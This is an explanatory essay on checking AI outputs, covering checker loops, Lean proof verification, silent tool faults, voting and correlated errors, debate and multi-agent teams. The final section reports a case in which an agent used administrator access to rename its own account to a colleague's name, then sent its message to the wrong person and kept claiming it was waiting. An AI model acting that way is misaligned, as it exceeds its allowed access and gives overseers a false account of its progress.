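A model doesn't have to judge its own answer if a program can test it. The test result depends only on the answer, so the false belief or misreading that caused the model's error doesn't affect the check. Developers use such programs to train models on problems with checkable answers, but a program can also check each answer as the model works.

Checking with tools usually happens in a loop. The model proposes an answer, and a program compares it with a list of rules. If the answer breaks a rule, the program sends back a message that names the rule, and the model tries again with that message in its prompt. The loop ends when the program accepts an answer or the model runs out of attempts.

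### A schedule with a broken rule

Suppose a model has to fit talks by Ana, Ben and Chen into three slots. Only one person can speak at a time, Ana has to speak before Ben, and Chen can't come at 9:00.

| Attempt | 9:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 | Checker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben | Ana | Chen | Rejected: Ana must speak before Ben |
| 2 | Chen | Ana | Ben | Rejected: Chen is unavailable at 9:00 |
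| 3 | Ana | Chen | Ben | Accepted |

The second attempt fixed one fault and introduced another, which also happens when models correct themselves. Here the new fault could not pass the program's check, because the program compares every attempt with all the rules.

This program is a sound checker, which means that it never accepts an answer that violates the rules it has. It also never rejects a schedule that meets them, though some sound checkers do. In the formula for accuracy after a check, the false-alarm rate f is therefore 0 and the detection rate d is 1. If a share r of the remaining wrong answers comes right on each retry, accuracy after k retries is

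1 − (1 − A)(1 − r)ᵏ

If half of the first answers are right and each retry fixes 30% of the remaining errors (r = 0.3), five retries raise accuracy to about 92%. In practice, r tends to fall each round because the easier problems are solved first. Accuracy still does not fall, whereas it can with repeated self-correction. The loop also leaves a list of unsolved problems that a person can take over.

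The answer key in the 2023 experiments on self-correction also kept models from changing right answers, but someone had to know the answers beforehand, while a schedule checker requires only the rules.

The content of a proof assistant's error messages may matter less than its reliable verdict on whether a proof is correct. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, reports that Goedel-Prover-V2, a model that writes formal proofs, solved 88.1% of the problems in one test without seeing error messages and 90.4% when it could use them to revise its proofs. Using the messages removed about a fifth of the failures.

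### What acceptance guarantees

The table ranks five kinds of checker by how much of an answer their acceptance covers.

| Checker | What acceptance guarantees | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | The conclusion follows from the stated definitions and axioms in every case | The formal statement may not express what people meant |
| Constraint solver | The answer satisfies every rule on the list | Someone may have left out a rule or written it wrongly |
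| Test suite | The program gives the expected output for every tested input | The program may fail on any other input |
| Calculator | The arithmetic is right for the numbers entered | The numbers or the operation may be wrong |
| Web search | Somebody has published a matching claim | The claim may be false, out of date or copied from a page with the same mistake |

A calculator is more dependable at arithmetic than a test suite is at finding bugs, but it covers only one step of the reasoning.

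A test suite can miss errors on inputs it doesn't include. Suppose a model writes a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. The function passes tests on 2000, 2023 and 2024 but gives the wrong answer for 2100, which is not a leap year because century years must be divisible by 400. Hundreds more tests would miss the error unless one of them used a year like 2100. If the same model also writes the tests, they may miss the error too, because a model that leaves the century rule out of the function is unlikely to test for it.

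### Letting the model propose and a program decide

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues based a general design, LLM-Modulo, on the loop in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). They reviewed research that cast doubt on whether language models could plan or verify their own plans, and their design requires neither ability. The model suggests plans, and outside critics, which may be programs or people, check them. If the critics are sound, any plan they accept meets the rules, even if the model is unreliable.

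The model can also help users fill in an incomplete request and help experts write the domain description that a critic checks plans against. Errors in this work are more dangerous than bad plans, because a sound critic will reject a bad plan, but if the domain description omits a rule, it will accept plans that break that rule.

The design is also less useful where nobody can write a sound checker. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) points out that tasks that depend on tacit knowledge have this problem, and that people may then mistake a language model for "as reasonable a critic as any". A simulator can sometimes do the checking instead. A person can too, but only if they can verify the answer.

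The doubts about planning are now mainly of historical interest because they concern models from 2024 or earlier. The Gemini Pro model in the June 2026 experiment, for example, solved nearly all of its satisfiability problems on its first try. But even a model that accurate doesn't identify its few wrong answers, while a simple program could find them all.

Systems that combine a language model with a sound checker have become much better at proving theorems. According to the lecture, the best openly available system of April 2025 proved 49 of 658 Putnam competition problems in a form that a proof assistant accepted. By January 2026, Aleph-Prover had proved 668 of 672. These scores depend on how many attempts each system could make, but the number of attempts doesn't affect the validity of an accepted proof.

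### Warning signs in equations

A check can also be useful without being sound, for example to decide which answers need a more expensive review. Yang, Cornelio and colleagues (2025), in *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models*, describe a system of this kind called EDCIM, which turns word problems into equations:

1. Phi-3, a small model that runs on local hardware, writes equations for each problem ten times.
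2. A program looks for warning signs, such as an unusually large number of equations or wide disagreement among the ten attempts. It has learned which signs matter from a small set of problems with known answers.
3. If the program finds a warning sign, a larger model receives the problem, the equations, an explanation such as "The system contains too many equations" and a suggested remedy. It then writes new equations.
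4. A symbolic solver, a program that manipulates equations exactly, computes the answer.

The researchers compared EDCIM with several alternatives on DRAW-1K, a set of algebra problems, and on GSM8K. One alternative was CRITIC, an earlier method that sends every answer for correction. The table gives results with GPT-4o as the larger model.

| Method | DRAW-1K: right answers | DRAW-1K: problems sent to GPT-4o | GSM8K: right answers | GSM8K: problems sent to GPT-4o |
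|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 alone | 75.2% | 0% | 52.2% | 0% |
| Phi-3, majority vote among solvable answers | 81.9% | 0% | 61.7% | 0% |
| EDCIM | 85.7% | 36% | 74.4% | 43% |
| CRITIC | 91.4% | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| GPT-4o alone | 91.6% | 100% | 84.4% | 100% |

EDCIM achieved about two-thirds of CRITIC's improvement over Phi-3, and it saved money by sending far fewer problems to the larger model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o did slightly better alone than when it corrected Phi-3's work through CRITIC, so anyone willing to pay for a GPT-4o call on every problem might as well have it solve them all.

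EDCIM's warning signs can't certify an answer, because they may flag a correct system that has many equations and miss a wrong equation in a short one. One setting controls how readily the program flags an answer, and so how many problems go to the larger model.

The solver at the end gives an exact solution to the equations it receives, even if the model wrote the wrong ones. Suppose Sarah is twice as old as her brother and their ages add up to 27. The right equations give 18 for Sarah and 9 for her brother. If the model instead writes that her brother is twice as old as Sarah, the solver will return 9 for Sarah.

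### A proof that readers can check without trusting the model

Mathematics in 2026 provides the strongest case for outside checking. Language models found proofs of major results, and mathematicians could confirm many of them with Lean, a proof assistant. A person or model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results, and does nothing else. Other programs help write proofs, but a bug in one of them cannot make the kernel accept an invalid step.

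A Lean proof is stricter than the way people normally write mathematics. The blog post *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives an example from a well-known argument about randomised algorithms. The argument requires nᵏ × 2⁻ⁿ to be less than 1, where n is the length of the input. With k = 2, this fails when n is 2, 3 or 4. A written proof can skip such short inputs, but a Lean proof has to deal with them separately.

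In October 2026, OpenAI used Lean to confirm that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem with at most three variables per condition. It held that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time, where n is the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that researchers had used it to derive many other results about which problems are hard.

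The model found an algorithm whose running time is roughly 2 to the power

n log log n / √(log n)

ignoring constant factors in the exponent and a factor that grows much more slowly. For large enough n, this exponent is smaller than cn, however small c is, so the hypothesis is false.

No one could have confirmed this by running the algorithm. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with this running time tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store such an input, so tests would show only that exhaustive search works, and the improvement could be checked only in the proof.

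*OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026) reports that the model produced its argument in ordinary mathematical language on October 16 and that a Lean version followed the next day. Anyone can run the Lean check, so readers don't have to rely on the model's own opinion of its proof. The 2026 Olympiad system relied on language models to read its proofs and offered no such check.

Checking a proof in Lean doesn't explain why the theorem is true. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to study the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had helped to formulate the hypothesis. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. A month later, Cook's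 *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported another simplification. These proofs let mathematicians follow the argument themselves.

Some mathematicians now wait to publish until the proof assistant Lean has checked their proofs. In September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster released three results on the equations of fluid flow with Lean proofs but held back a fourth because its Lean check had not finished, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

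### Does the theorem mean what people intended?

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people intended. The lecture on formalisation gives the example of the claim that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. A careless translation might be "if p is prime and p equals 4, then p is odd". Lean accepts a proof of this because 4 is not prime, so no number meets both conditions and the statement is true without showing that any actual prime is odd.

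The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone can define a complicated statement and call it "TheRiemannHypothesis" although it says something else. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, includes formal statements of several famous conjectures, and its maintainers have checked these statements. For a theorem that is not in the library, a Lean expert has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim.

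This matters most when a model writes both the statement and the proof. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that had found the arguments also wrote their Lean versions. The kernel's check of a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it. But if the model misunderstood the original problem, it could formalise the wrong statement and then prove it. A person who reads the statement should therefore compare it with the original problem, because comparing it with the model's explanation would be a primed check.

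Szeider examined the Lean statement of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker limit on the running time than the manuscript gives. According to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026), the Lean version squares the term log log n. Either limit refutes the hypothesis, but the Lean proof does not cover the manuscript's stronger one.

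A published theorem can also be narrower than the public claim about it. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* found that the published work narrowed the claim in ways the announcement had not mentioned, so the Lean check covered only the narrower theorem.

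The axioms need checking too, because Lean lets users add their own and its kernel treats them as true. Mintpath advertises *p-neq-np-lean* as a "machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP", although P versus NP is still a famous open problem in computer science. The project adds two axioms, which it describes as classical results with published proofs. Even if that description is right, Lean has verified only that P ≠ NP follows from the axioms as the project states them. A mistake in either statement could make the proof worthless.

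The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict checks. For everyday work, a mark in the editor shows that the kernel has accepted a proof. For a stricter check, a command lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including the placeholder Lean uses for missing proofs. The strictest check is for proofs that may be deliberately misleading, and the manual includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category.

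To check a submitted proof with a tool called comparator, a trusted person first writes the theorem in a separate file without a proof. Comparator then confirms that the submitted theorem matches it exactly, including all the definitions it uses, and that the proof relies only on permitted axioms. In its strictest setting, it also runs the proof through several independently written kernels, so a bug in one is unlikely to matter unless all the others share it. A mistake in the trusted person's statement of the theorem would still go undetected.

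### When a tool returns the wrong answer

An agent that uses tools may check against information that is itself wrong. A service can return an outdated price or an incomplete list in the usual format, with no sign of failure.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested how often agents notice faults in their tools, using 24 tasks in simulated environments, such as booking travel, trading shares and controlling a vehicle. Kraishan planted one fault in each run, except for comparison runs with no fault. Three kinds of fault produced an error message because a tool timed out, disappeared or rejected a parameter as though it had been renamed. In the fourth kind, the tool returned a believable but wrong result, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

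Six models completed 1,920 runs: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in a version that reasoned at length and one that did not. Another language model, which was not told whether there was a fault, read what the agent wrote after the tool's response and judged whether the agent had treated the response as a problem.

| What the tool returned | Runs in which the agent treated it as a problem |
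|---|---|
| Correct result | 26.8% |
| Timeout message | 91.6% |
| Message that the tool was missing | 91.2% |
| Message that a parameter was unknown | 91.2% |
| Wrong result with no error message | 58.8% |

Agents treated 91.3% of the faults with error messages as problems, compared with 58.8% of the faults without one. The 58.8% probably overstates how many wrong results they recognised, because they also raised problems in 26.8% of the runs where the tool had worked. If they would have raised false alarms at the same rate whatever the tool returned, they recognised only about 44% of the wrong results ((0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268)).

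These figures are approximate, because the judge agreed with a person on only 86% of the cases both assessed, and an agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it counted as missing it. Even so, the contrast is large, and it remains when the comparison includes only timeouts, which typically occurred at the same point in a run as the wrong results.

The versions that reasoned at length recovered about as well as the others. They noticed faults 9.3 points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Three pairs of models are too few to show that this holds for reasoning models in general, and in one pair the reasoning version sometimes wrote malformed tool calls that didn't run.

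Telling agents to check whether each result was what they expected did not help either. When Kraishan tried this with the two Claude models, they detected 59.6% of wrong results, compared with 60.6% before. A short warning had made models better at spotting silent errors in earlier work by Sun and colleagues, but those models judged a single result on request, whereas Kraishan's agents had to notice the error in the middle of a task.

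Agents that missed a wrong result didn't always fail the task. Runs with a wrong result ended in the expected state 60.4% of the time, close to the 63.3% agreement between two runs without a fault. But this measure covers only what the agent did to the simulated environment, so an agent could reach the expected state and still give the user a false figure.

Kraishan recommends checking the values that tools return as well as their error messages. A simple program could reject a fuel reading that exceeds the tank's capacity before the agent sees it. Catching a reading that is wrong but possible takes a second source or a repeated call. In this experiment each fault occurred only once, so repeating the call would have returned the right value. Repeating a call is less safe when the tool books a flight or transfers money.

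## Voting and debate among several models

Often no program can test an answer, but a developer can still ask several models the same question, or ask one model several times, and take the most common answer. Nobody has to judge any answer on its merits, but a wrong answer can win the vote even when some of the responses are right.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose five models answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability 0.8, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

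- Exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205
- Exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.410
- All five right: 0.8⁵ = 0.328

These add up to 0.942, so the vote removes more than two-thirds of the errors a single model would make.

Now suppose that the five models all give one shared answer half the time and answer independently the rest of the time. The correlation between any two models' errors is then 0.5, and the majority is right with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.942, or 87.1%. Adding more models, even a thousand, could not raise this above 90%, because half the time they would still give one shared answer that is right 80% of the time.

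Correlation reduces the effective number of independent checkers. If single answers have variance σ², the share of right answers among n independent ones has variance σ²/n. When every pair has correlation ρ, that variance grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The n correlated checkers therefore give as steady a result as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number out of 5 | Effective number out of 100 |
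|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n becomes. It describes how much the share of correct votes varies, so it is only a rough guide to the majority's accuracy. In the example, the five correlated models do slightly worse than three independent ones, which would be right 89.6% of the time.

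Voting also requires the right answer to be the most common one. If each of five independent models is right only 40% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the majority is right just 32% of the time. When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are split among the others. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove that the majority of independent voters becomes almost certainly right as their number grows, as long as the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. Voting is therefore least useful when the models tend to choose the same wrong answer.

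### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. The versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. The method can achieve the reliability in the first calculation above only if the versions fail independently.

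Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested the assumption that independently written programs fail independently, using 27 versions of one program. Each version had to pass a trial on 200 inputs before the researchers ran it on a million more (*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*). The versions were very reliable individually, but they failed together much more often than independence predicts, and the researchers rejected that assumption at the 99% confidence level. On some inputs, as many as eight versions failed at once.

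Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails at random on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on one input in a million, but in this example both fail on one in 10,000.

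The finding matters again because language models write programs cheaply. Writing every program several times used to be expensive, so the method was mostly limited to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again.

### How alike are the mistakes of different models?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 four-option questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, models that were both wrong matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

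Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, since some wrong options tempt almost everyone. The figures also measure only how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, not how often both fail on the same question. But that agreement matters for voting, because separate errors become a wrong majority when the models choose the same wrong answer.

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Picking the best model from each of three companies may therefore provide less variety than expected.

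Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. If they actually match on 91%, they have covered half of the distance from chance to perfect agreement:

(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to every option. Across 130 models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when compared only with models from other developers. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests and models that are now old.

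Shared mistakes are also a problem when one model grades another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim, Garg and colleagues describe one way this can happen, which is that a judge that marks by its own answers accepts every mistake it would have made itself.

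### What three copies of a model are worth

Newer models have the same problem. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) tested five models on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. Each player in their version followed one of two secret conventions. Under one, a colour hint meant "play this card" and a number hint meant "keep it", while the other reversed these meanings. The models read the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred which convention each player followed. The researchers took several answers from each model so they could measure how often three copies misread the same player.

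For players who had received a hint, and so had given some evidence of their convention, the results were as follows.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three copies wrong, if independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| All three copies wrong, as observed | 16% | 9% |
| Independent observers that three copies are worth | 1.64 | 1.11 |

The last row gives the number of independent observers, each as accurate as one copy, that would all be wrong together as often as the copies were. This is slightly different from what the formula above calculates. For the five models, the number ranged from 1.11 to 1.64.

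Claude Opus 5.5 makes about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but a larger share of its errors are ones that every copy makes. When one copy of Opus misread a hinted player, three others did too in 78% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. As models improve, they seem to lose their occasional errors first, which are the ones a vote can remove. At maximum effort, Opus used 13 times as many tokens per answer but was no more accurate on these players, and its three copies were worth 1.10 observers.

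Mixing models helped a little. In teams drawn from four different Claude models, all members were wrong together on 7.5% of hinted players, compared with 9.0% for three copies of Opus, even though the mixed teams' members were less accurate on average. Much of the overlap in errors remained because some players were hard for every model to judge.

People share errors too. Beaumaster and Schrater examined existing records of human judgements and found that three people labelling the same image were all wrong 39 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. The figure was 2.7 times for both judgements of emotion in video clips and forecasts of world events. A human panel therefore does not guarantee independent errors, and social pressures weaken double-checks further.

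Correlated errors can hurt or help, depending on how the answers are used. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and one serves as a backup for the other, both fail 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with identical ones. But if a task needs both models to be right, identical errors reduce its failure rate from 36% to 20%. Voting is a form of backup, so correlation makes it less effective.

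### A million steps without an error

A vote on the final answer comes too late if an early mistake has already spoiled the rest of the work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies voting to every step instead. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

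Their system, called MAKER, repeats four operations for every move:

1. A fresh call to a model, GPT-4.1-mini, receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model writes the next move and the position that results from it.
3. A program discards the reply if its format is wrong or it exceeds 750 tokens.
4. The program collects more replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then passes that answer to the next step.

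Suppose each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. Its probability is smaller by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ, because the original contains exactly k more right votes than wrong ones. The same factor applies to every such pair of sequences, so the winner is right with probability

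1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At p = 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer.

| Required lead (k) | Wrong decisions | Chance of a million right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically none |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically none |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four adds only about one call per step and, at the same reliability, would allow a task roughly 99 times as long.

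GPT-4.1-mini was more accurate than this on single moves, with an error rate of around one in a thousand for short replies, so Meyerson and colleagues chose k = 3. The system made every move correctly. A small model without lengthy reasoning was enough, and the researchers estimated that it was much cheaper for this task than the other proprietary models they considered.

The formula assumes that p is about the same at every step. It would fail if the model usually got even one step wrong. If p were 0.4 at one step, requiring a four-vote lead would produce the right move only 16% of the time, and requiring a longer lead would lower the chance further.

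In an early trial on 10,000 steps, the model never made an error on the same step in two separate runs. The full task, however, showed signs of correlated errors. When the program accepted long replies and repaired faulty formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Discarding those replies removed many of the double errors. A rambling or malformed reply was apparently a sign that the model had become confused. One step still took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

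### Which tasks can be cut up this way

The Towers of Hanoi suits the method unusually well. The method requires a task whose steps can be defined in advance, and each call must need only a short description of the current state. The right answer must also be more likely than any wrong one at every step. A program must be able to recognise when two replies are the same, which is easy for "move disk 3 to peg 2" but hard for two paragraphs of legal advice.

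The steps must be small for voting to be practical. If one call made 1,000 moves and each had a 0.99 probability of being right, nearly every reply would contain a mistake, and two replies would rarely match. By the researchers' formula, finishing a million moves this way with 90% reliability would cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting on single moves.

Routine calculation, copying data between records and following a fixed procedure probably meet these conditions. Choosing a research question or designing the procedure does not obviously meet them. Meyerson and colleagues call the first kind of work execution and the second insight. They tested only execution, since they gave the model its strategy. A short program can also solve the puzzle. The researchers have begun to test a version in which models vote on how to divide a task, and they report promising results on multiplying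 large numbers.

### What debate adds to a vote

Models in a debate see one another's work, unlike models in a vote. Each model first answers alone. In each later round, it reads the other models' answers and reasoning and may keep or change its own answer. After a fixed number of rounds, the majority answer wins.

The advantage of debate over voting is that a minority can persuade the majority. Suppose two models answer 12 and a third answers 15 with a correct argument. A vote gives 12, but a debate gives 15 if the other two accept the argument. But a wrong minority can also persuade a correct majority. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) notes that models in a debate can settle on a wrong consensus under social pressure.

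Choi and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect no net gain from debate. In their account, a model's belief works like a tally of votes, and each answer the model reads adds one vote. Suppose a model starts with four votes for the right answer and one for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 80%. It then reads five answers from models with the same belief. On average, four are right and one is wrong, so the tally becomes eight to two, which is still 80%. The belief may rise or fall in a particular debate, but its expected value stays the same through every round, which makes it a martingale.

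The crucial assumption is that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. If sound arguments win over more models than faulty ones, the average belief in the right answer will rise. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this account with a theory by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which debate outperforms a majority vote. The two theories start from different assumptions about how models respond to what they read, so they don't contradict each other. Only experiments can show which assumptions fit real models.

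### Debate and voting at equal compute

Collecting several answers can raise accuracy even without discussion, so a fair test of debate compares it with a vote as well as with a single answer. Choi and colleagues compared the majority of five models' first answers with the result after the models had debated. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on seven tests was 72.1% for a single model, 73.8% after two rounds of debate in which every model read all the others' answers, and 76.9% for the vote. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.3% and 72.4%. The vote was more accurate than debate even though it used only the first answers and therefore far less compute.

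The averages combine very different results. On arithmetic, voting raised Qwen's accuracy from 81% to 99%, while five rounds of debate lowered it to 67%. On common-sense questions, debate did slightly better than voting.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with voting more carefully, using 23 small open models. In each debate, three copies of a model answered in three rounds, giving nine answers in all. Each vote used nine independent answers from the same model. The table shows the percentage of right answers, averaged over the models.

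| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense (CommonSenseQA) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate improved on a single answer wherever there was much room to improve, but it never clearly beat the vote and did worse on common-sense questions. It also took 1.6 times as long and processed 3.4 times as many tokens, because every model had to reread the others' answers in each round.

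In a smaller test with up to five rounds of debate, the models changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. Accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after the first, then barely changed. But using independent answers instead of debate corrected about as many errors at lower cost.

The researchers had expected debate to work better among models that think differently. But giving each copy a personality, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, made the answers less accurate. They also tested 80 teams of three different models, which scored about one percentage point lower when they debated than when they voted. The accuracy of a team's members mattered more than their variety. This is consistent with the Hanabi result, in which mixed teams shared fewer errors, because mixing models can reduce the overlap between errors while also bringing in weaker members.

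These results come from small models and only 100 questions per test. The comparison is also easy to get wrong. In some debates, the transcript exceeded the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), and part of it was lost without warning. Correcting this turned debate's apparent 1.8-point deficit into a tie.

Debate may help more when the models have different information. Ferreira and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which it worked best in such cases. A model given a document that the others lack can contribute information that no vote among the others would reveal, whereas copies of one model given the same question can contribute only further attempts at answering it.

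Discussion may create shared errors. In the forecasting data that Beaumaster and Schrater examined, people on the same team, who saw one another's forecasts, were wrong together about 15% more often than people on different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training showed no such increase. Team membership may not have been random, so the link could have another cause, but it is a good reason to record every model's answer before discussion starts.

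### When more agents help with longer tasks

In all of these experiments, the models answered the same question. Agents can also divide a task among themselves, so one agent's error may spoil another's work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. Each team had about the same total compute as the single agent, so each member had less.

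The researchers tested four designs. In the independent design, agents worked separately, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In a centralised team, a coordinating agent assigned the work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debated as equals until they reached a consensus. A hybrid team had a coordinator and also let the agents talk to one another. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, for two of the designs on five of the six sets of tasks.

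| Tasks | Single agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Office work | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Software repair | 52.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another studies the company's filings and a third looks at its operations. The Minecraft tasks are harder to divide because they are short sequences in which every action depends on the last. A single agent crafted a stone wall by looking up the recipe and moving the blocks into place. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and it spent much of its limited compute on messages.

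Extra calls made MAKER far more reliable on the Towers of Hanoi, which is also a chain of dependent moves. The difference is that MAKER repeated each step until the answers agreed, instead of dividing the step among agents, and had no fixed budget to share out.

Dependence between steps also limits how much time a team can save. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents sets of 20 programming jobs. According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, five workers can finish at most 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of the work can run in parallel, and only 1.2 times as fast if 20% can. The teams gained speed when most jobs were independent, though usually less than the law's upper limit, and gained almost none when most jobs had to wait for others to finish.

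Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that teams tended to bring no benefit once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. A good agent leaves fewer errors to fix, but coordinating a team takes just as much work. The threshold is only a guide, since decentralised teams did better than single agents on office work, where single agents were already above it, and centralised teams did worse on command-line tasks, where single agents were below it. The researchers' statistical model correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but explained only about 37% of the variation in success rates.

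The researchers report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers, since independent agents failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. The amplification figure also did not predict success once the researchers had accounted for other features of the teams. The result is not evidence against voting, because nobody compared the independent agents' outputs.

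Teams whose members checked one another's work made about 23% fewer factual errors on average. A coordinator was especially good at catching omissions, such as an agent failing to use something the team had already established. Even so, centralised teams completed 46.3% of tasks overall, compared with 46.6% for single agents, probably because checking and messages used compute that the agents needed for the tasks.

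## How errors spread through agent systems and which reviews reach them

When agents work on a long task, one false belief can affect dozens of later steps, including steps taken by other agents. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a run in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server.

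### An account renamed and 81 turns of waiting

The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Alex in the directory. It then wrote a message addressed to Alex but sent it to someone else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had copied nothing and its account still had the wrong name.

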